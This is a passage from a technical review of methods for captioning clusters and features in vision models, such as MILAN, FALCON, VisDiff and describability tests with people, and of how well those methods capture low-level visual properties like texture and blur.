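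ImageSet2Text had the best score from the judge on both datasets, but it did not lead on every metric for the paintings. It scored 0.063 on SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations named in two captions, while GPT-4V with a grid of 36 paintings scored 0.177. Matching the reference captions also depends more on knowledge of art history than on accurate description. A caption about loose brushwork and pale colours might describe an impressionist set very well and still score poorly if it lacked the word "Impressionism". Riccio and colleagues note that these groups may depend on context not visible in the paintings.

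Feeding the graphs for each pair of sets into VisDiff in place of BLIP-2's captions raised the scores on the hard pairs to 66% (top-1) and 82% (top-5), so the repeated questions seem to collect details that short captions miss.

Finally, they asked 233 people to rate descriptions of 60 image sets, and 198 completed the study. Each participant saw 16 images from a set beside the set's description. On a scale from 1 to 5, the descriptions averaged 4.29 for clarity, 4.06 for detail, 3.96 for flow and 3.76 for accuracy. Deliberately wrong descriptions scored 1.43 for accuracy, so the participants were paying attention to the images. These ratings measure whether a description looks right to a reader, but they can't measure faithfulness to a vision model, because no model had grouped the images.

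The 80% rule has a similar limitation. In the invented cluster of striped photographs, "zebras" would pass because it is true of 85 out of 100 images. "Bold black and white stripes" and "daylight" might also pass. The description could then contain all three without showing which property distinguishes the cluster from the rest of the collection.

### Choosing the images for comparison

Comparing the cluster with other images can narrow the choice of caption, but the result depends on which other images are used. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* that a comparison set is essential for large collections. Without one, a description of traffic images is either trivial ("there are cars") or an endless list of everything visible.

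For low-level visual features, it can help to compare the cluster with images of the same objects. If the cluster shows zebras and the comparison images show all kinds of things, the caption "zebras" separates the two sets very well. If the comparison images also show zebras, only a caption that describes a difference in appearance, setting or action can score well.

The striped cluster contains 85 close-up zebras and 15 other striped images. Suppose a checker decides whether a caption fits each image, and the caption's score is the number of images it fits in the cluster minus the number it fits in a comparison set of 100 images. The checker recognises the stripes in only 80 of the cluster's 100 images. The comparison set could be random images, distant zebras whose stripes have blurred into grey, or close-up horses.

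| Caption | Fits in cluster | Score against random images | Score against distant zebras | Score against close-up horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebras | 85 | +85 | −15 | +85 |
| animals at close range | 85 | +82 | +85 | −15 |
| bold black and white stripes | 80 | +78 | +75 | +79 |

For instance, the checker finds bold stripes in 80 images of the cluster and in 5 of the distant zebras, which gives a score of 75. "Zebras" scores highest against random images, and the correct caption, "bold black and white stripes", scores lowest. "Zebras" scores poorly against the distant zebras because it fits all 100 of them. But those pictures also differ from the cluster in distance, so "animals at close range" scores highest. The close-up horses rule out that caption. Only "bold black and white stripes" scores high against all three sets.

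A comparison set rules out only captions that describe features it shares with the cluster, so any other difference between the two can end up in the caption. Captions that combine features are harder to rule out. "Zebras at close range" would score +85 in every column, and the only evidence against it would be the piano keys and the other 14 images without zebras. Rejecting it more firmly would require close-up images of zebras without visible stripes.

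Dunlap and colleagues compared well-matched sets of pictures from two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Both versions were given the same text prompts, so the sets had largely the same subjects. They also showed GPT-4 the captions in pairs, with both captions in a pair coming from the same prompt. Several of the top differences concerned appearance. The newer version's pictures had more "vibrant colors", with a score of 0.72, and more of them showed artworks in frames or on stands.

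The researchers then confirmed the findings without CLIP, by measuring pixels. Average colour saturation was 112.6 for the newer version and 110.5 for the older one. On 10,000 new prompts the gap was larger, at 98.0 against 93.5. Long, straight white lines, a sign of borders and frames, appeared in 13.6% of the newer version's images and 5.4% of the older version's. This is good evidence that propose-and-check can find and correctly name a low-level difference when the images' subjects match. Dunlap and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with unmatched prompts, so it is unclear how much of the success was due to the matching.

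Truetsch and colleagues build the matching into their method by cutting individual objects out of traffic images and comparing only objects of the same class, such as cars from one city with cars from another. Each cutout includes some of the surroundings, and a red frame marks the object. All 320 pairs in their benchmark involve differences that occur within a class of object. The same approach could help with clusters. The comparison could use images from the cluster with the closest centre, which is likely to show similar objects, instead of random images.

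### Captions for single features

Two methods for captioning single features, MILAN and FALCON, also favour descriptions that are specific to the feature. MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) developed in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, compares a description with the descriptions people give of other features, while FALCON compares images.

MILAN starts from human descriptions of about 20,000 neurons (single internal features) from seven vision models. For each neuron, three annotators saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the most active regions highlighted, and each wrote one sentence summarising what those regions showed. Because they compared several images side by side and looked only at the relevant parts, they often described appearance, such as "red objects", "plaid shirts" or "items with many thin lines in a row".

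A captioning network trained on these sentences estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the highlighted regions E with the words d. A separate language model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use the description for any neuron at all. MILAN generates 50 likely descriptions and picks the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

with λ = 0.2. The second term plays the same role as the contrast term in the formula of Laina and colleagues and favours descriptions that people rarely use elsewhere. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for a certain neuron and 0.05 in general, while "striped animals" has 0.08 and 0.001. With natural logarithms, "animals" scores −2.30 + 0.60 = −1.70, and "striped animals" scores −2.53 + 1.38 = −1.14. The more specific description wins even though it is slightly less likely for this neuron.

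Hernandez and colleagues measured how closely MILAN's descriptions matched human ones for models it had not seen in training. They used BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of two texts. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on four networks, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 without the second term. An older method that picks a label from a fixed list scored 0.21 to 0.25. Two later captioning networks trained on the same sentences did slightly better in a comparison in *DeViL* (2023), averaging 0.381 and 0.382 to MILAN's 0.362. Human descriptions are a rough standard, though, since different people's descriptions of the same neuron scored only 0.17 to 0.27 against each other.

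The descriptions people wrote show where low-level features are common. In a version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, adjectives made up 24.3% of the words used to describe neurons in the first layer and 10.2% in the fifth. Layers near the image tend to respond to colours and simple patterns, while later ones respond more to objects. MILAN reproduces this vocabulary but uses a higher proportion of adjectives than people do (19.8% of words, compared with 9.4%).

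Some of MILAN's descriptions are close to the human ones. It wrote "Orange and red objects" for a neuron that a person described as responding to "red colored objects". Other descriptions name the right kind of property but get it wrong, such as "Diagonal lines" where a person saw horizontal ones. In more serious errors, MILAN named a category of object when the person had described appearance, or the reverse. It called one neuron "Noodle dishes" when the human description was about yellow and green things of many kinds, including animals, food and instruments, and it wrote "Similar color patterns" for another that a person had described as "sea life". A large share of appearance words therefore doesn't guarantee that they are in the right captions.

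One experiment suggests that the wording of a neuron's description is related to how much the classifier depends on that neuron. When Hernandez and colleagues removed neurons from a classifier, its accuracy fell faster if they started with those whose descriptions had the most adjectives than if they chose at random. But such neurons are most common in early layers, where removing them may affect all later layers, so their location could explain part of the effect.

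Hernandez and colleagues criticise the cluster captions of Laina and colleagues for missing low-level features and suggest extending MILAN to clusters. MILAN would need some changes, because it relies on highlighted regions, which clusters lack. *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN depends on its collection of human descriptions, which limits its use for tasks that the collection doesn't cover.

### Striking out words with weakly activating images

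*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduces FALCON, a method that explains individual numbers in the representations of models such as MoCo without new human descriptions. For each number, FALCON finds the images where it is highest and crops them to the regions responsible. CLIP then picks the five best-fitting captions for each crop from 400 million web captions.

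FALCON splits these captions into nouns, verbs, adjectives and short phrases. A word's score for one image is the highest similarity of any caption that contains it, or zero if none does. Its final score is the average over all the images. If "shaggy" appears in captions with similarities of 0.35 and 0.31 for two images and doesn't appear for a third, its final score is 0.22.

FALCON then uses weakly activating images, which have a low value for the feature under study but whose representations are otherwise similar to those of the strongly activating images. It collects words for these images in the same way and removes those words from the list.

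One feature of the self-supervised model SimCLR responds strongly to komondors, large white dogs with corded coats. The highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). The weak images also showed white dogs, so FALCON removed "white" and "dog", leaving words for the coat's texture and the breed. The comparison favours words that distinguish the strong images from similar ones, rather than appearance words in general, which is closer to what a faithful caption needs.

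This comparison set has an advantage over the ones in VisDiff, because the model under study determines which images count as similar. Comparison images chosen by people or CLIP may match the cluster in ways that are irrelevant to the model. However, the rule for removing words is crude, because it removes any word that is a recognised concept for the weak images, even if the word fits the strong ones much better. If the strong images are bright red and the weak ones dull red, the rule could remove "red" even though the feature measures redness.

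Kalibhat and colleagues tested the words with people on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw both groups of images and the top six words for each feature, and judged 84% of the words to be relevant to the strong group and not the weak one. In a second study of 115 features, participants chose between explanations from three methods. They preferred FALCON's 86.4% of the time, MILAN's 13.5% and the older fixed-list method's 0.1%. FALCON had an advantage in this comparison because participants had to choose the description that best fit the strong images without fitting the weak ones, and MILAN had no access to the weak images.

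The evidence for low-level features consists mostly of examples. FALCON's words for the early layers of a supervised network described colours and geometric patterns, and the words became more descriptive towards the final layer. In another comparison, colours were also among the most frequent words for the final layers of all six models. The top five for MoCo were "white", "head", "face", "eye" and "black". Kalibhat and colleagues did not score colour or texture words separately, so it isn't clear how often those words are right.

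Many features remain unexplained. Only 17.7% of the numbers in MoCo's representation responded strongly to more than ten images, and even some strong features had no obvious theme. One feature of the self-supervised model DINO responded to both rockets and morel mushrooms, and Kalibhat and colleagues saw nothing the two had in common. Both are upright and taper towards the top, so the feature might respond to shape, but this is only a guess. They found that groups of two or more features often had clearer themes. For example, only the mushrooms activated both this feature and a second one.

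### When the checker misses the property

A checker can confirm a caption only if its scores reflect the property the caption names. In the striped example, the checker detected bold stripes in just 5 of the 100 distant zebras. A real CLIP model might do worse because it was trained on captions in which zebras and stripes often occur together. It could give a zebra picture a high similarity score for "bold black and white stripes" even when the stripes are invisible. If it matched the caption to 90 of the distant zebras, the caption's score would fall from +75 to −10, and the system would reject the right caption.

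The same can happen in ImageSet2Text. Suppose a model has grouped 100 photographs because they are blurred, and the language model correctly proposes "blurred". If CLIP can barely distinguish "blurred" from "sharp", perhaps 55 of the photographs will be closer to "blurred" than to "sharp". That is below the 80% threshold, so the description will not mention blur, and asking better questions or sampling more images would not help.

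Both groups report such errors. Dunlap and colleagues found that captions about position, such as "a plant to the left of the couch", often ranked too low because CLIP represents location poorly. Small changes in wording could also change the scores a lot. Riccio and colleagues report that CLIP wrongly confirmed some hypotheses and wrongly rejected others. WordNet caused further errors, because two terms under the same heading can both be true of an image. FALCON depends on CLIP at an earlier stage, to select captions, so if none of the selected captions mentions a texture, the word for it is left off FALCON's list.

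Some errors come from the proposals instead. VisDiff failed to distinguish cupcakes with buttercream from cupcakes with fondant because BLIP-2's captions were too general to mention the topping. Knowing which step failed is useful because a better checker would not have fixed this error, and a more detailed caption would not have fixed the one with the plant.

Existing benchmarks provide little evidence of how often a checker rejects true captions about appearance. VisDiff's benchmark leaves out position, size and image quality. Truetsch and colleagues built 80 of their 320 pairs by using CLIP to find the images that best matched a keyword and then discarding sets with too many mistakes, so these pairs are unlikely to include a property that CLIP fails to recognise. *VDiff-Bench* (2026), which tests models on differences between two single images, notes a related gap. None of the four earlier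 benchmarks it examines covers changes in meaning, written text and low-level features together across its different types of image.

For some properties, a simple measurement can replace CLIP. Dunlap and colleagues confirmed "vibrant colors" by computing saturation and confirmed the borders with an edge detector. Sharpness and brightness are also easy to compute from pixels, so a system could check captions about blur or light by measuring them and use CLIP for captions about objects. Texture and layout are harder to reduce to one number, and a checker for them would itself need to be tested on images where the answer is known.

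## Tests with people: can a caption replace the example images?

People can check captions too, and they see things that CLIP handles poorly, such as whether a plant is to the left or right of a couch. But asking them whether a caption is good mostly measures how convincing it sounds. Laina and colleagues therefore gave people a task with a right answer. Participants chose which of two images came from a cluster, using either ten example images or only a caption. If they do as well with the caption as with the examples, the caption can replace the examples, at least for this task.

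### Two images and one choice

Each task uses one image x⁺ from the cluster c and one image x⁻ from outside it, shown in random order. The participant has to choose the one that belongs to the cluster. Laina and colleagues define two scores:

learnability(c) = P(participant picks x⁺, given ten other images from c)

describability(c, t) = P(participant picks x⁺, given only the caption t)

Both probabilities are averages over randomly chosen images and participants, and guessing gives 50%. Participants don't have to name the cluster or judge whether it makes sense.

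The researchers divided the clusters into seven bands by purity, from 0.3–0.4 up to 0.9–1.0, and chose ten SeLa clusters and ten MoCo clusters from each band. They created 20 tasks per cluster and collected three answers to each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, or 600 answers per band for each method. They then reused the same pairs of images but replaced the examples with captions, either written by hand or generated by their automatic system. Each participant could answer only one caption task per cluster per day, so that nobody could learn a cluster from the tasks. In total, 25,829 people answered about 12,000 different tasks.

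To check the method, the researchers also tested 20 ordinary ImageNet categories. Participants chose correctly 99.0% of the time with example images and 95.6% of the time with the category's name. They may have done slightly worse with names because some are ambiguous. Two of the 20 categories are the butterflies "admiral" and "monarch", and someone who sees only the word might look for a naval officer or a king. If people guessed on just two categories, the average would fall by about five points.

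### Ten examples against one caption

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the wrong image came from another cluster chosen at random. The first number in each cell is for SeLa and the second for MoCo.

| Purity | Ten example images | Hand-written caption | Automatic caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 / 89.8 | 84.2 / 78.3 | 78.7 / 83.7 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 / 93.8 | 95.3 / 95.0 | 93.3 / 90.7 |
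| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 / 96.5 | 94.3 / 96.5 | 94.5 / 92.7 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 97.0 / 96.3 | 96.0 / 96.8 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 98.0 | 94.8 / 97.3 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 / 99.5 | 99.0 / 97.8 | 98.2 / 98.7 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 / 99.2 | 98.8 / 98.5 | 97.3 / 97.3 |

In this test, captions worked almost as well as example images. Averaged over the seven bands, SeLa's clusters scored 94.2% with examples, 94.9% with hand-written captions and 93.3% with automatic ones. The averages for MoCo were 96.8%, 94.3% and 93.9%. Above a purity of 0.4, automatic captions always scored over 90%.

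The results also confirm that purity underestimates how much sense a cluster makes to people. Clusters with a purity between 0.5 and 0.8 often don't match any single ImageNet category, but participants who saw examples from them chose correctly at least 96.5% of the time.

The result for the lowest band is less clear. SeLa's score with examples is 71.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68.0 to 75.4%. This interval treats the 600 answers as independent, though they cover only ten clusters. If those clusters differ a lot from one another, the score for another ten from the same band could easily fall outside the interval.

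In this band, SeLa's captions did better than the example images. Laina and colleagues explain that a caption such as "low quality photo" can be more explicit than a few examples. Many of the low-purity clusters consist of blurry or grainy pictures. Someone who sees ten such pictures of different things will probably look for a common object, find none and guess. With the caption, they know to look at picture quality. Agreement between participants fits this explanation. It was 32.8 with examples and 63.7 with hand-written captions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

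People can therefore overlook a low-level visual feature even when every example has it, so a low learnability score doesn't prove that the images have nothing in common. The pattern was reversed in MoCo's lowest band, where participants scored 89.8% with examples and 78.3% with hand-written captions. They apparently recognised something in the images that the captions did not express well. Participants scored 83.7% with automatic captions on the same clusters, so a hand-written caption isn't always the best one.

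### Wrong images from the nearest cluster

When Laina and colleagues submitted their paper to the conference NeurIPS, one reviewer objected that random wrong images made the task too easy. For a cluster of dogs, the wrong image might be a teapot or a bridge, and almost any hint would be enough to reject it. The researchers responded with a harder version, which takes the wrong image from the most similar other cluster. Let α(c) be the average vector of the images in cluster c. The hard negatives for c come from the cluster

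c* = arg min over c′ ≠ c of |α(c) − α(c′)|

which is the cluster whose average vector is closest. The table compares the two versions, again with SeLa first and MoCo second. Participants saw ten example images in both.

| Purity | Random wrong image | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8 / 89.8 | 55.3 / 56.8 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2 / 93.8 | 60.0 / 63.2 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2 / 96.5 | 71.8 / 62.5 |
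| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 63.2 / 64.7 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0 / 100.0 | 65.3 / 63.5 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8 / 99.5 | 63.8 / 64.3 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8 / 99.2 | 72.2 / 74.8 |

The average for both models fell to about 64%. If people either know the answer or guess, a score of s means they know it in a fraction 2s − 1 of the tasks. At 64%, that is 28% of the tasks, and they guess in the other 72%.

Laina and colleagues attribute much of this drop to over-fragmentation. With three times as many clusters as ImageNet categories, one recognisable group is often split across several clusters. If an algorithm splits 800 similar pictures of snow leopards into two clusters at random, nobody can tell which one a new picture belongs to. Both clusters would score about 50% in the hard test, though each is easy to understand and would score almost 100% against random images. The researchers therefore advise against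 using the hard test alone to judge whether a cluster is coherent.

An average of 64% could mean that people see a faint difference between most neighbouring clusters, or that they see a clear difference in about 28% of cases and none in the rest. A split with a low score isn't necessarily arbitrary, because the model may use a difference that people don't notice.

The harder test used only example images, not captions, so the describability scores all come from comparisons with random images. Some captions, such as "biological species perched on a branch", which 27 SeLa clusters share, would probably fail against hard negatives. If the nearest cluster to one of the 27 is another of them, the caption applies equally to both, and people who read it can do no better than chance.

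### What a partly true caption can score

Laina and colleagues regard describability as a measure of faithfulness, but a wrong caption can still lead people to the right image, as "zebras" does for the striped cluster. A simple model of the task shows how high such a caption can score. Let q be the share of images in the cluster that fit the caption, and r the share of wrong images that fit it. Participants choose correctly when only the image from the cluster fits, choose wrongly when only the other image fits, and guess when both or neither fit. The expected score is then

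q(1 − r) + ½[qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)] = ½ + (q − r)/2

Suppose a model has grouped images of objects made of felt, and 60% of them are tennis balls, while the rest might be hats, slippers and toys. Random wrong images almost never show a tennis ball, so r is close to zero. A person given the caption "tennis ball" would get 60% of the tasks right by using the caption and half of the remaining 40% by guessing, for a total of 80%.

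The correct caption might not even score higher. The table compares "tennis ball" with "things made of felt" under different assumptions.

| Caption | Fits in the cluster (q) | Fits among wrong images (r) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| tennis ball | 60% | 0% | 80% |
| things made of felt, if people always recognise felt | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| things made of felt, if they recognise it in 60% of the images | 60% | 0% | 80% |
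| tennis ball, when half the wrong images also show one | 60% | 50% | 55% |

If people have trouble recognising felt in small photographs, the right caption and the wrong one get the same score. The last row shows how a harder comparison could show that "tennis ball" is the wrong caption. That caption's score drops to 55% if the wrong images come from a neighbouring cluster where half the pictures show tennis balls during a match, too far away for the felt to be visible.

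On this model, a score of 98% against random images is good evidence that a caption is true of nearly the whole cluster, since q must be at least 96%. But the caption may not name the property that groups the images. If all the felt objects were tennis balls, both captions could score 100%.

Using random wrong images also hardly lowers the scores of captions that are too general. If the caption about species on branches fit every image in its 27 clusters and no other images, then for each of those clusters it would wrongly fit the images in 26 of the 2,999 other clusters. That is 0.9% of the wrong images, so the caption would still score 99.6%. An experiment with 60 answers per cluster could not distinguish that from a perfect caption's 100%.

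Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found the same weakness in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, which tested 18 ways of scoring explanations of single features. One was the AUROC, which VisDiff uses to rank captions and which measures essentially the same thing as a choice between two images. They made correct explanations too general by doubling the number of images marked as fitting. A reliable score should then fall by at least 0.1 percentage points for more than 90% of the features, but the AUROC did so for only 59%. It failed mainly on features that respond to few images. A cluster that holds one image in 3,000 is just as rare, and doubling the number of images its caption fits would lower a perfect AUROC of 100% to 99.98%.

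Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scores that also depend on how many images outside the group fit the caption. One such score divides the number of images that are in the group and fit the caption by the number that are in the group, fit the caption, or both. A caption that fits exactly 27 clusters of equal size scores 1/27, or about 0.04, while a perfect caption scores 1. The low score would show that the caption is too general, though this method still couldn't distinguish between two properties that always occur together.

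Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that when a caption fits neither image, people may choose the closer match instead of guessing, which the formula doesn't account for. If the caption names the wrong food and one image shows food while the other shows a car, they will probably choose the food. A cluster of soups could then score very well with the incorrect caption "a slice of pizza". If 5% of the random wrong images show food, participants would guess in those tasks and choose correctly in the other 95%, scoring 97.5% overall.

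The reviewer suggested asking people directly how well the captions fit. Laina and colleagues had designed their test to avoid such subjective judgements, but they added a study where participants rated the automatic captions from 1 ("extremely bad") to 5 ("excellent"). The ratings followed roughly the same trend as describability. However, some highly coherent clusters received low ratings because the captioning network couldn't identify the specific kind of thing they showed. Asking people to choose between a cluster image and a random one can hide this kind of error, because "dog" may be enough to find the right picture even when the caption names the wrong breed.

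A third reviewer complained that captions such as "a close up of a snow leopard" give away the answer by naming the category. Laina and colleagues replied that their clusters aren't predefined categories, so there is no answer to give away. This is a fair reply, but the example shows another limit of the random test. SeLa has one cluster of snow leopard portraits and another of snow leopards seen in full. The words "close up" distinguish the two clusters but barely affect the score, because a random wrong image rarely shows a snow leopard. After the replies, all the reviewers except this one recommended accepting the paper.

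### Searching the web with a caption

Tests with people are slow and expensive. The image search that Laina and colleagues used to compare versions of their captioning formula also serves as an automatic substitute for them. If a caption describes its cluster well, searching for that caption should return many images that SeLa assigns to the cluster.

The top-1 score is the percentage of pictures that SeLa assigns to the right cluster, and the top-5 score is the percentage for which the right cluster is among SeLa's five most likely ones. The two-way score imitates the test with people. It measures how often SeLa gives a picture found with the cluster's caption a higher probability of belonging to the cluster than it gives a random picture found with another cluster's caption.

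The researchers compared searching with a caption to searching with an image from the cluster. The image was either random or the most representative one according to a separate vision network. They calculated top-1 and top-5 scores for all 3,000 clusters and for the selected clusters that people had tested.

| Search query | Top-1, all | Top-5, all | Two-way, all | Top-1, selected | Top-5, selected |
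|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image | 4.83 | 12.83 | 82.50 | 7.16 | 17.62 |
| Representative image | 4.05 | 17.41 | 86.00 | 12.48 | 27.74 |
| Caption selected by shared words | 6.12 | 16.06 | 87.77 | 12.18 | 28.18 |
| Caption selected without the contrast term | 7.64 | 19.10 | 89.48 | 11.71 | 27.14 |
| Caption selected with the full formula | 7.88 | 20.29 | 91.18 | 12.57 | 30.21 |
| Hand-written caption | – | – | – | 18.35 | 34.30 |

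The full formula was the best automatic method on every measure, though dropping the contrast term lowered the two-way score by only 1.7 points. Searching with an image worked less well than searching with the best caption, but this doesn't show that captions are better than examples in general, because the search engine received only one image and chose results using its own definition of similarity.

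The same captions scored 91.18% in the two-way comparison and 7.88% when SeLa had to pick the right cluster out of 3,000. A picture can easily resemble a cluster more than a random picture does and still not belong to it. The reviewer who asked for hard negatives cited this gap as further evidence that comparisons with random images are too easy.

Hand-written captions also have a much clearer advantage here. They raised the top-1 score on the selected clusters from 12.57% to 18.35%. In the tests with people, hand-written captions for SeLa's clusters beat automatic ones by an average of only 1.6 points, but both kinds scored so close to 100% that there was little room for a difference. Even with hand-written captions, SeLa assigned more than four out of five pictures to other clusters. Over-fragmentation probably explains part of this, since a good picture of a snow leopard may end up in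 the wrong snow leopard cluster.

Searching the web for a caption brings in new pictures, which can sometimes show that the caption is wrong. Suppose a model groups images by bold stripes and the caption is "zebras". A search for "zebras" will also return distant animals whose stripes are hard to see, and the model should put those elsewhere. The search doesn't help if the new pictures have both the property in the caption and the property the model uses. For example, tennis balls are covered in felt, so new pictures of them could land in a felt cluster and seem to confirm the caption "tennis ball". A search for "felt" would be more informative because it should also return hats and craft materials. If these landed in the cluster too, that would be evidence against "tennis ball".

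The results also depend on how the search engine interprets a caption. A search for "low quality photo" might return advice on repairing bad photographs, illustrated with sharp pictures. The score would then be low even if the caption were right. Laina and colleagues call the method a weak test of a caption's quality.

### Later versions of the test

The reviewers also questioned whether the tests with people were useful enough to justify their cost, and one noted that they covered only two models. The researchers replied that interpretability studies often rely on human judgement despite the cost, and that the two models, SeLa and MoCo, represent two major families of self-supervised learning. In a 2022 follow-up, Laina and colleagues used no human participants so that they could compare many more models.

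Some recent studies repeat parts of the design without captions. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people chose further images for a concept, found the odd one out and named concepts. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) describes a test in which participants match a group of 24 images to one of two other groups. These tests measure whether people can learn a visual group, but not whether words can replace the images.

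In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) examined how well people can score on a common test for single features without understanding the feature. Participants see images that activate a feature strongly and images that activate it weakly, then decide which of two new images activates it more. As a control, the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information about the feature. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on features of the model ResNet-50 and 53.6% on features of the model ViT-B/32. They could sometimes find the answer by elimination. If the weak images all showed corn, for example, they could reject a new picture of corn without knowing what the feature responds to.

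Accounting for the baselines in the control experiment reversed the ranking of the two models. ResNet-50 had scored higher in an earlier study, with 83% against 80% for ViT-B/32, but ViT-B/32 gained more over its baseline, about 27 points against 23.

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi don't show participants weakly activating images in their tests, so these baselines don't apply directly. A similar control would still be useful for captions. Participants could receive the caption of a different but related cluster, such as a pizza caption for a cluster of soups. Their scores would measure how much of a caption's success comes from naming roughly the right kind of thing.

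Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with other tasks, including writing a short description of a feature. Their results give a reason for caution about hand-written captions, because people can feel sure that they have found the common property and still disagree about what it is. Of the six models, DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, had the highest average confidence for descriptions of its features (3.68 out of 5) but the least agreement between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

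Language models can do the participants' task at a much larger scale. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) gave a language model an explanation of a feature and captions of small image regions, and asked it to predict how strongly each region activates the feature. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. However, half the test images activate the feature strongly and the other half are random, which again makes the random images too easy to tell from the others. Oikarinen and colleagues found that correlations on this kind of sample often fail to detect explanations that are too general.

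In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to a describability test with hard negatives. They sampled 1,000 features and chose five pairs of images for each. The images in a pair have similar overall representations but activate the feature very differently. GPT-5.6-Terra, which can read text and images, had to decide which image in each pair activates the feature more. It received either strongly activating images or a text description it had written from those images. In a further version, it also received images that activate the feature weakly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for features of DINOv3.

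| Test images | Text only | Strong examples | Strong and weak examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (NABirds) | 62.8 | 66.3 | 73.0 |
| Birds (CUB) | 59.0 | 64.3 | 70.3 |
| Cars | 61.5 | 67.4 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet | 74.1 | 74.7 | 76.9 |

On ImageNet, the caption was almost as useful as the examples it was based on. On birds and cars, where the images differ in finer details, the caption was 3.5 to 5.9 points worse, so it had lost some of what the examples conveyed. Adding weakly activating images helped more than replacing the caption with strongly activating ones, probably because weakly activating images show which details don't matter.

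With text, scores on birds and cars are only 9 to 13 points above chance, far below the scores of over 90% that automatic captions reached in 2020. Harder pairs may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also differ in other ways, including who answered and whether the captions described clusters or single features. Gu and colleagues also left out features with more than 20% of their activation in the background. This may have removed features that respond to blur, lighting or layout across a whole picture, which are among the properties captions are most likely to miss.

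## What captions say about clusters united by appearance

When the images in a cluster share a colour, a texture or a kind of blur, a caption about an object can still be true of many of them. In several of the founding study's clusters, the automatic system seems to have mistakenly described an object instead of the shared appearance. Newer tests of vision-language models give some idea of why this happens and whether later models would do better.

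### Felt, black circles and motion blur

The appendix to the founding study shows images from selected clusters with their automatic captions. Laina and colleagues suggest that the images in one SeLa cluster share "felt material", but the caption was about a tennis ball. The images in another SeLa cluster seem to share a black circle, and the caption was about a cup of coffee. Both captions name the most conspicuous kind of object in the cluster. Coffee in a cup looks like a dark circle from above, so the coffee caption probably fits some of the images but leaves out what links them to the others.

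Raters can miss this kind of error if the question is too lenient. Laina and colleagues also asked raters whether each caption fit at least one image in its cluster. "Tennis ball" would pass that test if only one image in the cluster showed a tennis ball.

A MoCo cluster of very low purity is harder to interpret. Laina and colleagues suggest describing it as "motion blur in dynamic scene" and count its automatic caption as a failure. But they also note that most clusters of such low purity have no visual similarities, and that even people struggle to find a common concept in them. The captioning network may have lacked words for blur, or the images may have had little in common.

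All three interpretations come from people looking at the images. Laina and colleagues write only that the shared property "could perhaps" be the material felt, and they did not test whether SeLa would put a felt hat in the same cluster. If SeLa would not, "tennis ball" might be a better caption than it seems.

### Dozens of dog clusters with the same captions

Repeated captions are more systematic evidence of trouble, because Laina and colleagues counted them across all clusters. Ignoring function words such as "in" and "the" lowers the number of distinct captions further, from 2,136 to 1,931 for SeLa and from 2,070 to 1,859 for MoCo. The table shows how many clusters received each of the most common captions. A dash means the caption is not among that model's ten most common.

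| Caption | SeLa | MoCo |
|---|---|---|
| biological species perched on a branch | 27 | 36 |
| dogs playing in the grass | 21 | 18 |
| dogs sitting on the floor | 19 | – |
| a dog in a dog | 18 | 13 |
| a dog with a dog | 17 | 16 |
| biological species in the grass | 14 | 14 |
| dogs in the grass | 11 | 17 |
| dogs in a field | 11 | – |
| dogs sitting in the grass | – | 13 |

The odd phrase "biological species" probably comes from the training data. In Conceptual Captions, broader terms replace many specific names, so the captioning network learned to write "biological species" where a person would write "robin".

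About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds, so dogs should fill roughly 360 of SeLa's equal-sized clusters. Six captions about dogs cover 97 clusters, about a quarter of that number.

Laina and colleagues concluded that the models do not mainly group dogs by breed from clusters they found by searching the captions for "dog" together with "grass" or "sleeping". Clusters with "grass" in their captions are likely to show dogs on grass, so that similarity is unsurprising. Similarities in fur colour and pose are better evidence because these were not search terms. They are still impressions from a few clusters, and only later studies measured how much colour and texture contribute to the grouping.

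A caption such as "dogs in the grass" omits the colour of the fur, even though words such as "white" and "brown" are fairly common. The captioning network may have left these words out, or it may have included them for many images and the selection step then chose a caption without them.

### Successful captions and the limits of examples

Some captions do describe the difference between similar clusters. Those for indoor and beach volleyball name the setting, which is semantic content.

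The captions for snow leopards also distinguish portraits from full-body views. This difference in framing is closer to a low-level visual feature, but the captioning network could still express it, presumably because people often write "close up" under photographs. Whether a caption mentions a property may depend more on how often people write about that property than on how low-level it is.

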